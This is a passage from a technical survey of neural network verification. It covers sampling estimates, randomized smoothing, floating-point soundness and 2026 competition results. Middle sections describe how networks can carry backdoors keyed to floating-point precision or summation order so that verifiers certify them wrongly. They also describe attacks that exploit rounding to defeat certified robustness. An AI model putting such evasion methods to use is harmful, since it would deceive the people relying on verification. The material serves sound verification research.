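A network with six layers of squares can have degree 64. Suppose it has one input and all its values on the grid lie in [0, 1]. Subtracting 0.5 puts them between −0.5 and 0.5. If the grid has 12,288 points, the divisor is 2/3, so p − 0.5 never exceeds 0.75 and p never exceeds 1.25. Nobody had to look at the weights. (Grid points that lie closer together near −1 and 1 do better still, because a polynomial can be steepest there. Spacing them evenly in the angle θ, where x = cos θ, reduces the count to a small multiple of k.)

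The number of points needed still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Moving from the maximum to the nearest grid point takes one step per input, and each step can lower the value by up to (h/2) × k² × M. With five inputs of degree 64, keeping the total drop to half of M takes about 10²³ points.

A network with ReLU or sigmoid activations has no polynomial degree, and no finite set of test values limits what it does elsewhere, as the spike in the running example shows. That spike shows up only in the weights, which must produce a slope of two million for the output to rise by 1 within half a millionth. Any limit on how fast the output changes therefore has to come from the weights, through K or computed bounds.

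### CLEVER: estimating the limit from samples

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) tried to get around this by estimating the slope limit statistically. Its method, CLEVER, scores the robustness of the network at an image x₀. Let g be the correct class's lead over a rival. If g falls by at most L per unit of distance, the rival can't win within a distance of g(x₀)/L.

CLEVER estimates L by drawing batches of random points around x₀, computing the size of the gradient of g at each point, and keeping the largest value from each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to these maxima and uses the fitted upper end as its estimate of L. The score is g(x₀)/L, capped at the radius of the sampled region.

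Extreme value theory can estimate a maximum somewhat beyond the largest sample, but only if the samples contain some information about it. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a case where they contain none. It places a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network, which rounds each input value to one of 255 levels per unit. The network behaves almost as before, and small changes that fooled it still do. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, so every sampled gradient is 0. CLEVER then estimates the Lipschitz constant L as 0 and gives the highest possible robustness score.

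A staircase with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so one could object that CLEVER doesn't apply to it. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp. With 3,072 inputs, if the ramps cover a trillionth of each input's range, there is about a 0.3% chance that even one of a million random points lands on a ramp. Rounding inside a computer can unintentionally have a similar effect. Goodfellow warns that an estimate of a bound doesn't prove the bound.

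*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), a reply from CLEVER's developers, computes gradients of the raw scores, before the final step that can flatten them. It also argues that if many points are sampled, some will probably fall outside a masked region. This reply deals better with accidental masking than with deliberate masking. CLEVER scores are a reasonable way to compare ordinary networks, but a high score doesn't prove that a network is robust.

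### What clean random samples guarantee

Without a limit on the slope, random samples can still bound how much of the region violates the property. Suppose a share ε or more of the box violates it. A random point misses the violating part with probability at most 1 − ε, so n independent points all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For this to be no more than δ, we need

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

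With ε = δ = 0.001, this gives 6,905 points. If all of them satisfy the property, we can be 99.9% confident that less than 0.1% of the box violates it. The number of points doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network, and sampling also works for activations that no other method can handle.

The guarantee doesn't cover smaller violating regions. If the violating region fills 10⁻¹⁰ of the box, 6,905 points have about a one in 1.4 million chance of finding it. Ruling out a region of that size with the same confidence takes 69 billion points with no violations.

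When a network has many inputs, a box can have a tiny volume and still be wide in every dimension. With five inputs, a box with 10⁻¹⁰ of the whole region's volume has sides 1% as long as the region's, but with the 784 inputs of a digit image, its sides are 97% as long. A violation can thus span almost the whole range of every pixel and still be very unlikely to turn up in random sampling. Gradient attacks don't draw points at random, so they may find such a violation within a few steps.

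### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses samples to give a guarantee for every input in a ball, but the guarantee applies to a smoothed classifier G, not to the original classifier F. G gives x the label that F returns most often on x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

Suppose F returns label A for a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above 1/2. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that G then returns A for every input within a straight-line distance of

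σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

from x. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The worst case is a classifier that returns A on one side of a flat surface and another label on the other side. Moving x a distance r towards the surface lowers the share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches 1/2 exactly at the certified radius. Any other classifier with the same p loses A more slowly. The argument never looks inside F, so the network can be of any size.

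Samples can give a lower bound on p, which nobody can compute exactly. If 100,000 noisy copies all get label A, the formula for unanimous samples gives 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993, which certifies a radius of 3.81σ. Certifying a radius of 5σ at the same confidence would take about 24 million noisy copies, all labeled A.

Suppose F gives one label when the running example's output is at most 1, and another when it is above 1. The spike is then a counterexample for F. With σ = 0.1, at most four in a million noisy copies land on the spike, so it barely affects G, and the certificate for G is correct even though F has a counterexample. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to use G, which takes many runs of the network for each prediction.

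The certified region is also a ball, not a box. With 3,072 inputs, the corner of a box with half-width r is about 55r from the centre, so the largest box that fits in a ball of radius 0.5 has a half-width of about 0.009, or 2.3/255 on the usual colour scale.

### Conformal output sets

Conformal prediction gives a set that contains the output for most random inputs. The method runs the network on n random inputs from the box and gives each output a score, such as its distance from a central prediction. A new random input's score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. So if the radius is the largest of 999 scores, a new output lies within it with probability at least 99.9%. If the score combines all of the network's outputs, such as by taking the largest deviation in any of them, one radius can cover thousands of outputs.

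The guarantee with 999 points needs far fewer samples than the one with 6,905 because it is weaker. Its 99.9% is an average over both the new input and the 999 sampled ones. For a particular sample of 999, the chance that the set covers at least 99.9% of the box is only about 63%, compared with 99.9% for a sample of 6,905.

Ladner and colleagues list this method among the techniques of two entries in the 2026 competition, NNV and its successor n2v, both from Vanderbilt University. NNV's developers say that it scales better to large networks and inputs than their exact and over-approximating methods, but offers only probabilistic guarantees. A conformal set may leave out some true outputs, so it can't support a sound unsat verdict. Its guarantee also applies to inputs drawn at random from the box, so it offers little protection when somebody chooses an input to cause a failure.

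### How much of the box violates the property

We can't tell from a single counterexample whether a network fails at one isolated spot or across a tenth of the region. Box splitting can measure the share of the region where it fails, using either samples or guaranteed bounds on each box. Computing that share exactly is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all solutions of a logical formula.

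*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents a sampling method called ε-ProVe. The method adds an output neuron that is negative exactly when the property fails, then draws 3,500 points in a box. It labels the box safe if the neuron's values are all at least 0 and unsafe if they are all negative. Otherwise, it halves the box and repeats, stopping at a smallest box size, ε.

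The same sample-size formula can cover many boxes at once. For a single box, 1,379 sampled points with no violations show with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of the box violates the property. To get the same guarantee for all of 10,000 boxes together, 3,250 such points per box are enough, because the required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of boxes.

On a network with two inputs, ε-ProVe found 78.50% of the region safe in 0.4 seconds, while an exact method took 234 minutes to find 79.1%. On an ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe returned 2,462 boxes covering 97.47% of the region in 27 seconds. The safe share estimated from a million random points was 99.25%. The guarantee allows up to 0.5% of each safe box to violate the property, which is not much less than the estimated 0.75% of the whole region that violates it. The boxes therefore can't be used as a list of places where the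 network never fails.

If only the size of the violating share matters, plain sampling is hard to beat. Sampling the million points took 0.6 seconds and gave an estimate accurate to about 0.02 percentage points. Marzari and colleagues also map where the safe inputs are.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, replace the samples with linear bounds, which makes the result certain. Their algorithm keeps a lower and an upper limit on the share of inputs that violate the property, starting at 0% and 100%. When the bounds show that a whole box violates the property, the algorithm raises the lower limit by that box's share of the inputs. When they show that a whole box satisfies it, the algorithm reduces the upper limit by that share. It then splits the undecided boxes, starting with the most probable.

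In the running example, the property "f is at most 0.9" is violated on 55% of [0, 2]. After one cut at 1, the bounds show that f equals 1 throughout [1, 2], so the violating share is at least 50%. Halving the box containing 0.9 three more times shows that the property holds on [0, 0.5], [0.5, 0.75] and [0.75, 0.875], so the share is at most 56.25%.

Boetius and colleagues compared the methods on ACAS Xu networks. Each figure is the percentage of the region that violates a property about a distant, slow intruder.

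| Network | Certain limits after 10 s | After 1 hour | Exact share (time) | ε-ProVe's upper limit at 99.9% confidence (time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17 to 2.92 | 1.12 to 1.75 | 1.43 (8 h 46 min) | 3.61 (65 s) |
| 4,9 | 0.00 to 3.31 | 0.08 to 0.29 | 0.15 (12 h 21 min) | 0.73 (20 s) |
| 5,8 | 0.90 to 4.13 | 1.97 to 2.57 | 2.20 (4 h 35 min) | 4.52 (57 s) |

On two of the three networks, ten seconds of bounding gave a better upper limit than ε-ProVe reached in about a minute, and the limit from bounding is certain. Bounding did better in 13 of the 36 cases overall, so sampling still gave the better limit more often. On network 4,9, the lower limit was still 0.00% after a minute, so the algorithm had not yet shown that any violation exists.

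Boetius and colleagues prove that the two limits converge if the set where the output exactly equals the threshold has no volume. They therefore still converge if the output touches the threshold at a single point, because the undecided boxes around that point shrink to nothing. A plateau at the threshold has volume, so for "f is at most 1" half of the running example's region stays undecided forever with plain interval bounds. Even when the limits converge to 0%, an upper limit of 0.0001% after a finite time doesn't prove that the property holds.

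The same algorithm can check statements that compare probabilities, such as whether a network approves applicants from a disadvantaged group at least 80% as often as others. On a census benchmark with one to eight input variables, it finished in less than 30 minutes for each case with up to seven variables, but with eight it took more than an hour. Splitting on neurons could help when there are many inputs, but the resulting pieces are no longer boxes, and finding their probability takes a lot of computation. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) split on both inputs and ReLUs. They approximate the safe region from the inside with separate polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces. They apply the method to a handwritten-digit classifier, which has far more inputs than earlier methods of this kind could handle.

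## Do the guarantees survive floating-point arithmetic and software errors?

The soundness proofs for interval and linear bounds assume exact real arithmetic, but most verifiers use floating point. Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of binary digits, so the computer rounds any result that needs more. In single precision (32 bits), the next number after 1 is about 1.00000012, so a result of 1.00000005 becomes 1.

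Rounding can turn a correct bound into a wrong one. Suppose we add the constant 0.00000005 to the output of the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) on [0, 2]. The maximum is now 1.00000005, so the property "the output is at most 1" is false. Linear bound propagation gives exactly this maximum, but a single-precision program stores it as 1 and returns unsat.

The network itself also runs in floating point. If it computes f in single precision and then adds the constant, its output never exceeds 1, so the unsat verdict is correct for the program even though it is wrong for the mathematical function. A proof can also be correct for the mathematical function but not hold for the deployed network.

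### raSAT's two protections

raSAT protects its interval bounds by rounding outwards. It rounds the lower end of every computed range down and the upper end up, so the range still contains every true value. In the example, the upper limit would become 1.00000012, and the property would stay undecided.

Test points need a separate check, because rounding can make a polynomial look positive where it is zero or negative. As Vu, To and Ogawa describe, raSAT searches for solutions in ordinary floating point and then confirms each one with iRRAM, a software package that guarantees a limit on the round-off error.

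Few network verifiers protect against floating-point rounding errors. Of the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues describe, only PyRAT comes with a claim of floating-point soundness, and its developers limit the claim to CPUs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, included the claim a year earlier without that limit, but PyRAT ran on a machine without a graphics processor (GPU) that year and on one with a GPU in 2026. The descriptions of the other GPU tools, including α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA, contain no claim about rounding.

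### Inputs that exploit rounding

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier. MIPVerify translates the network into linear constraints with yes/no variables and passes them to the solver Gurobi, which calculates in double precision (64 bits). The networks classified handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images and ran in the PyTorch framework.

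PyTorch can compute a convolution, the main operation in image networks, in several ways that round differently. Jia and Rinard also found that changing a single pixel value by less than a millionth made the output jump about irregularly, although no ReLU changed state. Their attack has three steps:

1. Take an image that MIPVerify certifies and darken it until the verifier only just certifies it.
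2. Use the verifier to find the input in the box around this image where the correct class has its smallest lead, which is now almost 0.
3. Change small patches of that input by random amounts of up to 0.0000002, staying inside the box, until PyTorch returns a different label.

The attack produces an image that MIPVerify's proof wrongly ruled out. Jia and Rinard found such images for all five PyTorch implementations they tested, two on CPUs and three on GPUs.

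Better training cannot remove the starting points for this attack. Jia and Rinard prove that they exist for every continuous network that classifies some input robustly and assigns more than one label. The worst-case lead changes continuously from positive to negative as the centre of the box moves, so it passes through every small positive value.

They conclude that a verifier that ignores rounding gives no safety guarantee against malicious inputs, and that verification must model the arithmetic of both the verifier and the deployed network. They also suggest using quantized networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic.

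This attack only works when the lead is smaller than the rounding error, so for an ordinary network a verifier could defend against it with less computation by requiring a larger lead. This defence needs a guaranteed limit on the rounding error, and it fails if the attacker also chooses the weights, because a network can amplify a tiny error into a large one. Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker who controls the weights can make CROWN give wrong results too.

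### Networks built to mislead verifiers

Someone who downloads a network may use a verifier to decide whether to trust it. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues built a network with a backdoor, a hidden part that changes its behaviour, and designed it to cause numerical errors in a verifier's optimisation solver.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, ran eight verifiers on it in ten settings. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all rely on such optimisation, missed the backdoor. DeepPoly, DeepZ, GCP-CROWN and the 64-bit versions of β-CROWN, which rely on bound propagation, found it. (The two remaining settings gave no result.)

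Szász and colleagues then built networks that also mislead bound propagation. Their backdoors respond to the way a computer adds numbers. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

gives 0, while double precision gives the exact answer, 1. A neuron that computes this sum can detect the precision and switch the backdoor on or off.

The order of addition can serve as a trigger in the same way. Suppose a neuron adds 512 copies of 1/256, then adds 2²⁴ and subtracts it. In single precision, adding from left to right gives exactly 2. If the computer starts with 2²⁴, rounding removes each small term and the result is 0.

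Outward rounding does not help here, because a verifier that adds from left to right never has to round. Its range is [2, 2], which excludes the 0 that another program computes. If the verifier starts with 2²⁴ instead, outward rounding widens the range to [0, 1024], which contains both results.

The team put such neurons into a digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy. Turning the backdoor on reduces the accuracy to 0.11%. Each verifier then checked robustness on 100 images and counted as misled if it certified any of them. In the table, "exact sum" is the value over the real numbers.

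| Trigger | Exact sum | Value that turns the backdoor on | Settings misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 1 | 0 | 9 of 9 |
| Double precision | 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Order 1 | 15 | anything but 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Order 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 of 10 |
| Order 3 | 512 | 0 | 10 of 10 |

In three of the rows (single precision, order 2 and order 3), the exact sum leaves the backdoor off, so the verifiers were right about the mathematical network and wrong only about some of its deployments. The failure in the double-precision row is more serious. The 32-bit version of β-CROWN certified a network whose backdoor is on over the real numbers, so its verdict was wrong about the mathematical network too.

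Some of the triggers work in ordinary software. In PyTorch on a GPU, the order 1 network's accuracy was 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten. The order 2 backdoor turned on in one of the eight environments tested. The order 3 backdoor turned on in none of them, although it would if the numbers were added in a certain order.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic with outward rounding covers the deployed output if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order and precision as the deployed network. If the order is unknown or varies from run to run, the verifier has to find the orders that give the smallest and largest results. Sorting the numbers by size does not always find these orders, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding them is NP-hard. Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not solve this problem, because the deployed network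 still rounds. Szász and colleagues conclude that verifiers should target the network as deployed and will have to make strong assumptions about its environment.

An honestly trained network is unlikely to contain such a detector, so the result matters most when the network's supplier has a reason to deceive and knows how the network will run.

### Planted counterexamples

Verifiers can also give wrong answers because of programming mistakes. These are hard to notice, since nobody knows the right answer to most difficult benchmark problems. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network, and no other tool found a counterexample. The organisers later traced Marabou's results to problems with its use of an external solver.

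*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) builds problems with a known answer. It picks a random point near the edge of each box and trains the network to misclassify that point, while adversarial training makes the network robust at the other points that attacks reach. These two goals conflict, so the training requires the wrong class to win by only a small margin and reuses up to 300 recent attacks at each step. Half the problems have no planted point, so developers cannot assume the answer is always "sat" (a counterexample exists).

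Planted counterexamples were kept only if strong attacks missed them, including projected gradient descent with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In two networks examined more closely, an average change of less than 0.001 per input was enough to restore the correct label.

Any unsat verdict on these 206 problems is wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per problem:

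- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT wrongly verified problems on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of an image with their averages. On one of these networks, both tools returned unsat for all nine problems when they split on activations.
- The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified all 10 problems on a tanh network and 19 of 20 on vision transformers.
- PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no wrong unsat verdicts, but neither supported the transformers.

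The first error came from auto_LiRPA, the library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. It handled pooling correctly only when the window moved by its own width, and otherwise returned wrong bounds without warning. The two tools gave the same verdict because they shared this bug, so their agreement was not evidence that the verdict was right. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect that its error came from the interaction with Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

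Giving no wrong verdicts on this benchmark is weak evidence that a tool is sound, because a tool that runs out of time also gives none. PyRAT found none of the planted counterexamples.

Point samples can expose some of these bugs during a normal run. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, compares each neuron's value at tested inputs with the range it has computed for that neuron. If any value falls outside its range, the bounds are wrong.

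### When does a counterexample count?

If two tools in the competition return conflicting results, the one that returned sat must provide a valid counterexample. Rounding makes "valid" hard to define, and earlier competitions allowed small violations of the constraints. Ladner and colleagues explain that this is a problem because a tolerance on the input region enlarges it, and the larger region may contain a counterexample when the original does not.

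In the running example, f(x) = x for x between 0 and 0.9, so the query "f(x) > 0.9 on [0, 0.9]" is unsat. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, the point 0.90005 counts as inside the region, and f exceeds 0.9 there. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both answers would be acceptable under the rules.

The 2026 rules check the reported input against the original limits without any tolerance. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on a CPU, and sort the result into one of three classes:

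- **Correct:** the output meets the query's conditions exactly. The tool gets full points, and any tool that returned unsat gets a penalty.
- **Correct with tolerance:** the output misses the conditions by at most 0.0001. The tool gets full points, but the result does not count against tools that returned unsat.
- **Incorrect:** anything else.

Tools that give contradictory answers can still both earn points. For example, the query "f(x) ≥ 1.00005 on [0, 2]" is unsat, but a tool can also earn points for answering sat with x = 1, because f(1) = 1 is within the output tolerance. That sat answer no longer counts against a tool that correctly answered unsat. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because ONNX Runtime also rounds. Using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime makes the verdict on a borderline input repeatable, but it does not show what the exact output is.

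### Wrong results in 2026

The competition report gives one count per tool for incorrect results and missing counterexamples together.

| Tool | Count | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest spread widely |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on ACAS Xu |
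| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools, among them PyRAT and the second-placed Vibecheck, had none. An AI coding tool wrote Vibecheck over two months.

A last-minute bug in Agate's code for writing out counterexamples made them invalid, so its count of 955 does not mean 955 false proofs. The tool received no credit for any sat result. The report gives no cause for the other tools' errors, though SobolBox can return a false unsat by design. The networks in safeNLP, the benchmark of sentence encodings, have 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons, so network size does not explain the errors there.

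The organisers know the answer to every SAT ReLU problem in advance. Each network encodes a logical formula, and half of the formulas are satisfiable. A counterexample must set every input to exactly 0 or 1, so an attack that only gets close to those values has not found one.

A wrong verdict can go unpenalized when nobody knows the correct answer. On the cGAN benchmark of image-generating networks, SobolBox received credit for nine unsat verdicts, while no other tool proved more than eight. The ninth may be right, but SobolBox's method does not prove it.

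The vision transformer results raise the same doubt as in 2023. ACT verified all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN verified 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most properties with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. ACT may handle transformers better, but the competition's checks cannot confirm this.

### Certificates for unsat

A sat verdict comes with evidence that anyone can check by running the network. In the competition, an unsat verdict comes with none. A proof certificate would supply it by listing the cases into which the verifier divided the problem, with the numbers that make the bound work in each case. For "f is at most 1" on [0, 2], split on the second neuron, two entries are enough:

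- **Neuron on:** f = x − (x − 1) = 1.
- **Neuron off, so x − 1 ≤ 0:** the multiplier β = 1 gives f = x ≤ x − β(x − 1) = 1.

A small separate program checks that the cases cover the whole box, that no multiplier is negative, and that the arithmetic is right. It can use exact fractions, because floating-point weights are fractions. It doesn't matter how the verifier found β, because an error in the certificate can make the checker reject a proof but cannot make it accept a false one. For example, if rounding had left β at 0.9999, the limit in the second case would be 1.0001. The checker would reject the certificate as a proof of "f is at most 1" but accept it as a proof of "f is at most 1.25". In deeper networks, the certificate must also justify the range it uses for each unstable neuron.

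A checker of this kind would have caught the pooling error, provided that it had its own correct description of the pooling layer.

Checking takes longer as the number of cases grows. On the small CIFAR-10 network where β-CROWN went through about 208,000 cases per property, a complete certificate would have about 100,000 final cases, each with its own multipliers. The checker doesn't have to search or take gradient steps, but it computes with exact fractions, which grow longer with every layer and slow it down.

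Ladner and colleagues name proofs for unsat verdicts as a longer-term goal of the competition. They point to growing research on such proofs, including *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, and work by Elboher and colleagues on proofs for verifiers that use abstraction, which replaces a network with a simpler one. Zhou and colleagues consider proof-producing verifiers limited in practice because they are tied to one base verifier and cannot test the many tools that other groups develop.

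A certificate in exact arithmetic also covers only the network over the real numbers. The order 2 and order 3 networks are harmless over the real numbers, so a checker would correctly accept a proof of their robustness, but the backdoor could still activate when the computer adds the numbers in a different order.

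## How do the methods compare on current benchmarks?

The 2026 competition gives the broadest current comparison. Ladner and colleagues report that 13 tools attempted 3,373 problems from 24 benchmarks in its regular track. Some tools implement only part of the loop, so comparing them shows roughly what each part contributes. Agate splits boxes but has only interval bounds, SuperSimple has linear bounds but never splits, and the leading tools combine linear bounds with splitting.

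### Scoring and hardware

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The limits are short, at 116 seconds for an ACAS Xu problem, 100 for CIFAR-100 and 20 for safeNLP, the benchmark of sentence encodings. Every team chose one of several Amazon cloud machines that cost the same to rent. Ten teams picked a machine with a 24-gigabyte GPU, while SuperSimple, SobolBox and nnenum ran on one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

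For each benchmark, the organisers add up a tool's points, divide them by the best tool's points and multiply by 100. A tool with a negative total gets 0. The highest possible score is therefore 2,400, and a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080. Tools get no extra points for answering faster within the time limit.

| Tool | Score | Counterexamples | Unsat verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
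| α,β-CROWN (1st) | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck (2nd) | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT (3rd) | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 |
| SobolBox (12th) | 450.8 | 355 | 204 |
| Agate (13th) | 0 | 0 | 254 |

Agate's zeros come from the bug that invalidated its counterexamples, so only its proofs are informative. SobolBox's unsat verdicts come from sampling and are not proofs.

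### What each tool runs

Agate, by David Shriver, is the entry most similar to the raSAT loop. It runs a simple attack in parallel with plain interval bound propagation, and splits the input box when the interval bounds are inconclusive. Shriver calls it an early implementation, so its results are a lower bound on what this method can do.

Konstantin Kaulen's SuperSimple runs a gradient attack, then computes CROWN bounds, then α-CROWN bounds. Kaulen built it as a baseline to show which benchmarks have become easy.

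α,β-CROWN goes on from there to branch and bound on inputs or neurons, with multipliers and cutting planes. For small networks it can also hand the problem to the solver Gurobi. In the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, its team describes another addition, Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a counterexample. This resembles the backward shrinking in interval constraint propagation. For neural Lyapunov functions, the team says it can cut the problem size and the running time by more than half.

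Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, write Vibecheck over two months. It scored within 3% of the winner and gave no wrong verdicts, so an AI system can now reproduce most of the state of the art from published methods. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, α-CROWN-style slopes, an optimiser for yes/no variables, and branch and bound on a GPU. It also uses star sets, each described by a centre, some directions and linear constraints on how far to go in each direction. Wehbe and Bak also work on nnenum, an older star-set verifier for CPUs, which came 11th.

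PyRAT relies on several kinds of zonotope. It splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

### What splitting adds

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The 85% overstates the strength of its attack, because 662 of the counterexamples come from safeNLP, where SuperSimple found every one. On the other benchmarks, SuperSimple found 345 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 520.

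A plain gradient attack missed 175 known counterexamples. Of these, 95 are in six benchmarks where it found none, 45 were planted in SoundnessBench, and 16 are in SAT ReLU, where inputs must be exactly 0 or 1. On ACAS Xu, it missed 9 of 47, and on CIFAR-100, it found all 33 that any tool found. The attack is thus enough to find most known counterexamples in image classifiers.

Hardware partly explains the difference in proofs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used a GPU to prove a property of the larger CIFAR-100 network with α-CROWN alone, without splitting. SuperSimple, which uses the same bounds without a GPU, proved nothing on that benchmark within 100 seconds per problem. The benchmark's designers had also removed every property that ordinary CROWN can prove.

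Small networks give a fairer test because a GPU matters less on them. On safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters, SuperSimple proved 161 of the 418 true properties and α,β-CROWN proved all of them. Splitting therefore accounts for more than half of the proofs even on these networks, which have one hidden layer.

The ReLUSplitter benchmark tests the role of unstable neurons more directly. It mixes original networks with rewritten versions in which neurons that had a fixed state over the input box no longer have one. Each rewritten network computes the same function as its original but is harder to bound. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 96 true properties, and SuperSimple proved 28. On a rewritten network, the slack comes from the way the network is written, as with the two forms of the running example.

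### Interval bounds with splitting

Agate and SuperSimple can be compared on the benchmarks that both entered. Each figure is the number of true properties that the tool proved.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Agate: intervals, box splitting | SuperSimple: linear bounds, no splitting | α,β-CROWN: both kinds of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL (lattice networks) | 2 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 0 | 14 | 59 |
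| ACAS Xu | 5 | 85 | 54 | 139 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 162 | 161 | 418 |
| SAT ReLU | 2 to 100 | 1 | 31 | 50 |
| Distribution shifts | 792 | 0 | 53 | 64 |
| Malware images | about 4,000 | 0 | 120 | 121 |

Intervals with box splitting did better than linear bounds without splitting on ACAS Xu and equally well on safeNLP. Intervals with box splitting proved nothing on the two benchmarks in the table that have hundreds of inputs or more, as expected from the box-count estimate.

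LinearizeNN shows that having few inputs is not enough for box splitting with intervals to work. Its network has four inputs, which describe an aircraft's position on a taxiway and the surroundings. The first part of the network turns them into a camera image, and the second part uses that image to steer. The intervals probably widen too much as they pass through both parts, which makes the constant C in the box count large. Nine tools, including SobolBox, which only samples, settled all 60 problems.

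SobolBox did well on other small benchmarks too. It was right on all 32 TLL problems and recognised 115 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties. Of its 204 credited unsat verdicts, 203 come from benchmarks with at most five inputs.

### A few inputs: ACAS Xu

The table below compares the same six tools on three benchmarks. Each cell gives the unsat verdicts and then the counterexamples.

| Tool | ACAS Xu (5 inputs, 186 problems) | CIFAR-100 (3,072 inputs, 200 problems) | Power grid (22 to 402 inputs, 69 problems) |
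|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 / 47 | 127 / 33 | 62 / 6 |
| Vibecheck | 139 / 47 | 125 / 33 | 60 / 6 |
| PyRAT | 139 / 47 | 88 / 31 | 34 / 6 |
| SuperSimple | 54 / 38 | 0 / 33 | 17 / 0 |
| SobolBox | 115 / 42 | not entered | 0 / 3 |
| Agate | 85 / none valid | not entered | 0 / none valid |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within the 116-second limit. When Katz and colleagues introduced these problems in 2017, some took days to solve and some runs never finished.

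Tighter bounds save a lot of time here, as they did for ReluVal. Agate needed 38, 51 and 97 seconds for three of its ACAS Xu proofs. α,β-CROWN took about 1.6 seconds for each, and PyRAT, which splits inputs on problems of this size, took about 1.2.

### Many inputs: CIFAR-100

The CIFAR-100 benchmark contains two residual networks, whose layers add their input back to their output. The networks have 17 and 19 convolutional layers and up to 3.8 million parameters. Box splitting is impractical with 3,072 inputs, so the tools that proved the most properties split on neurons instead. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved more than 120 properties, PyRAT proved 88, and SuperSimple proved none.

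The verifier NNV returned 93 unsat verdicts, more than PyRAT, but some or all of them may not be proofs. NNV picks a method for each benchmark, and one of its methods is conformal prediction, which does not produce proofs.

Splitting on neurons still takes a lot of computation. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* examined α,β-CROWN's searches on five networks that classify digits or CIFAR-10 images, where the search trees had 163 to 2,535 nodes, depending on the network. The usual search computes new bounds after every split. On every network, the bounds improved or stayed the same in at least 96.6% of steps. BMiner uses this by splitting several neurons at once and, when the bounds suffice, searching backwards for the earliest point at which they would have been enough. This cut the average running time by 17% to 30%.

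The hardest image problems use six networks trained with MTL-IBP, a certified training method. Their designer chose 60 problems according to how long α,β-CROWN took on them, including 18 that it had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. With a six-hour budget for the whole benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple solved 11, all by finding counterexamples.

Most of the problems that remain unsolved involve networks with many inputs. α,β-CROWN solved 1,832 of the 1,834 problems in the ten benchmarks whose networks all have at most 402 inputs, and 1,332 of the 1,539 problems in the other 14, which are mostly about images.

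### Functions that are not piecewise linear

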